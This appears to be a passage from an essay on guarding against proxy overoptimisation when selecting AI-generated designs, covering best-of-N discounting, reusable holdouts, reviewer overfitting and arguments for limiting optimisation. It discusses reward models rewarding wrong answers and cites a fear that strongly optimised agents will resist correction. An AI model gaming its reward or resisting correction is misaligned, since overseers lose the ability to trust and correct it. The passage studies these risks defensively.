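Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, automated a discount of this type for best-of-N. They trained a small network on a language model's typical answers to predict how a reward model represents them internally. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, so they subtracted its weighted error from the reward model's score.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. With the discount, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1% with 512 candidates.

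On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks the small network wasn't trained on, ordinary best-of-N fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. With the discount, it fell less, from 18.5% to 11.0%. Discounting can't make up for a reward model whose scores favor wrong answers, and Yu and colleagues did better by ignoring the reward model and picking the answer with the smallest prediction error. That method peaked at 22.9% and ended at 22.1%.

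The results come from a language model with three billion parameters, tested on questions with known answers. A penalty for being unusual will also lower the score of a specification that is unusual because it is better. Yu and colleagues argue that an earlier method, which kept the whole selection close to the model's usual answers, was too conservative to benefit from more candidates. Their own method is less strict, but it may still keep choosing the old kind of research assistant when a laboratory wants a new kind.

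### Reviewers who have seen too many drafts

A panel that reviews revision after revision gradually loses its value as a test. Holdout data, which an analyst sets aside to check a finding, has the same problem. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, *Science*, 2015) points out that the check is valid only if the finding doesn't depend on the holdout data. That condition fails once the analyst uses the result of one check to decide what to try next.

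In their simulation, an analyst had 10,000 records to explore and 10,000 more as a holdout. Each record had 10,000 random measurements and a label that was in effect a coin toss, so no method could predict it with better than 50% accuracy. The analyst kept measurements that seemed related to the label in both sets, combined 500 of them into a prediction rule, and tested the rule on the holdout. Its measured accuracy was over 63%.

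Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, a blog post about the paper he co-wrote, describes this happening in machine-learning competitions. Teams repeatedly submit models, see their scores on a hidden test set, and adjust to those scores until their leaderboard positions improve but their models do not.

A panel's comments can have the same effect. Suppose a draft specification has ten flaws and the panel can see six of them. The oracle revises until the panel has no objections. The panel would then approve the draft whether it had four flaws left or none, so its approval is no evidence about the four it can't see. If a fresh reviewer who usually catches half of such flaws finds two, the laboratory can estimate that about two more remain. Pan and colleagues' experiment with essays also supports using a fresh reviewer, since the judge with no record of earlier rounds gave scores close to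 the human ones.

Dwork and colleagues say the safe remedy is to collect fresh data for every check that depends on earlier ones, but this is so expensive that people often don't do it. The laboratory would have to reserve some reviewers and tests that never influence which design wins. Suppose quality has a variance of 1, and each of six reviewers makes independent errors with a variance of 3. If all six choose the best of 100 drafts by their average score, the winner's quality is about 2.0 above the average draft's. If only three choose, it is about 1.8 above. The laboratory loses some quality but gets three opinions of the winner that the selection hasn't inflated.

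The laboratory must also avoid sending the reserved reviewers one design after another until something passes. If each flawed design has an independent 10% chance of passing the final check, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 65%. The laboratory should therefore decide in advance how many attempts it will allow.

Dwork and colleagues devised Thresholdout, an algorithm that lets an analyst reuse a holdout safely without seeing its data. For each question, it compares the answer from the exploration data with the answer from the holdout. If they roughly agree, it returns the exploration answer, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ, it returns the holdout answer with a little random noise. Reuse is guaranteed to be safe until the number of disagreements reaches roughly the square of the number of holdout records.

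The laboratory could use this method for automated tests, such as measuring a prototype's error rate over thousands of experiments. It doesn't work for a panel's written comments, which are not averages over random samples. It also protects only against overfitting to a particular sample. If the experiments all last less than a week, new ones that are just as short still won't reveal the rule that drops failed runs from very long logs. The reserved reviewers should therefore have different backgrounds from the first panel, and the reserved tests should cover different conditions.

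### The case for a limit on optimization

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI systems. Training never satisfies its objective perfectly, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and the training process stops short of the best solution. The objective also never fully captures what developers want. Because of these gaps, strong optimisation could raise the score while making the result worse.

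El-Mhamdi and Hoang's work implies that the outcome depends on whether extreme errors are more common than extreme differences in quality. Maier and colleagues reply that nobody can know this in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal. They consider the harmful case a plausible default and conclude that developers cannot find the point where optimisation starts to do damage. They suggest stopping training early to leave a safety margin, or restricting a model's capacity so that optimisation can't go past a certain point. Their larger fear is that strongly optimised agents will resist correction, which would apply more to the successor than to a disinterested oracle.

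The argument supports caution, but it doesn't tell the laboratory where to stop. If nobody can locate the breaking point, the laboratory can't tell whether its margin is large enough. The mathematical results also cover only particular families of distributions, and light searches have often been harmless or useful. Aouad and colleagues could calculate how much selection their proxies would support, but only because a gold model gave them the true score. A quantilizer's safety depends on the rate of dangerous designs in the source, which is also unknown, instead of on the breaking point. That is an improvement only if the laboratory has good reason to believe the rate is low.

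Limiting optimisation also assumes that a little of it helps. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives a counterexample in a small model with five possible outputs, where the average true reward is 0.31 without optimisation. Optimising for one proxy raises the reward to about 0.67, but further optimisation cuts it to 0.40, so stopping early would work. Optimising for another proxy lowers the reward from the start, whether by direct optimisation or best-of-N.

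Before choosing a limit on the number of drafts, the laboratory could test whether its panel picks better than chance. It could take a number of small components whose quality it can measure later, ask the oracle for two drafts of each, let the panel pick one from each pair, and compare the panel's choices with random ones. If the panel does no better than chance, the laboratory should not use its scores to choose among 1,000 drafts.
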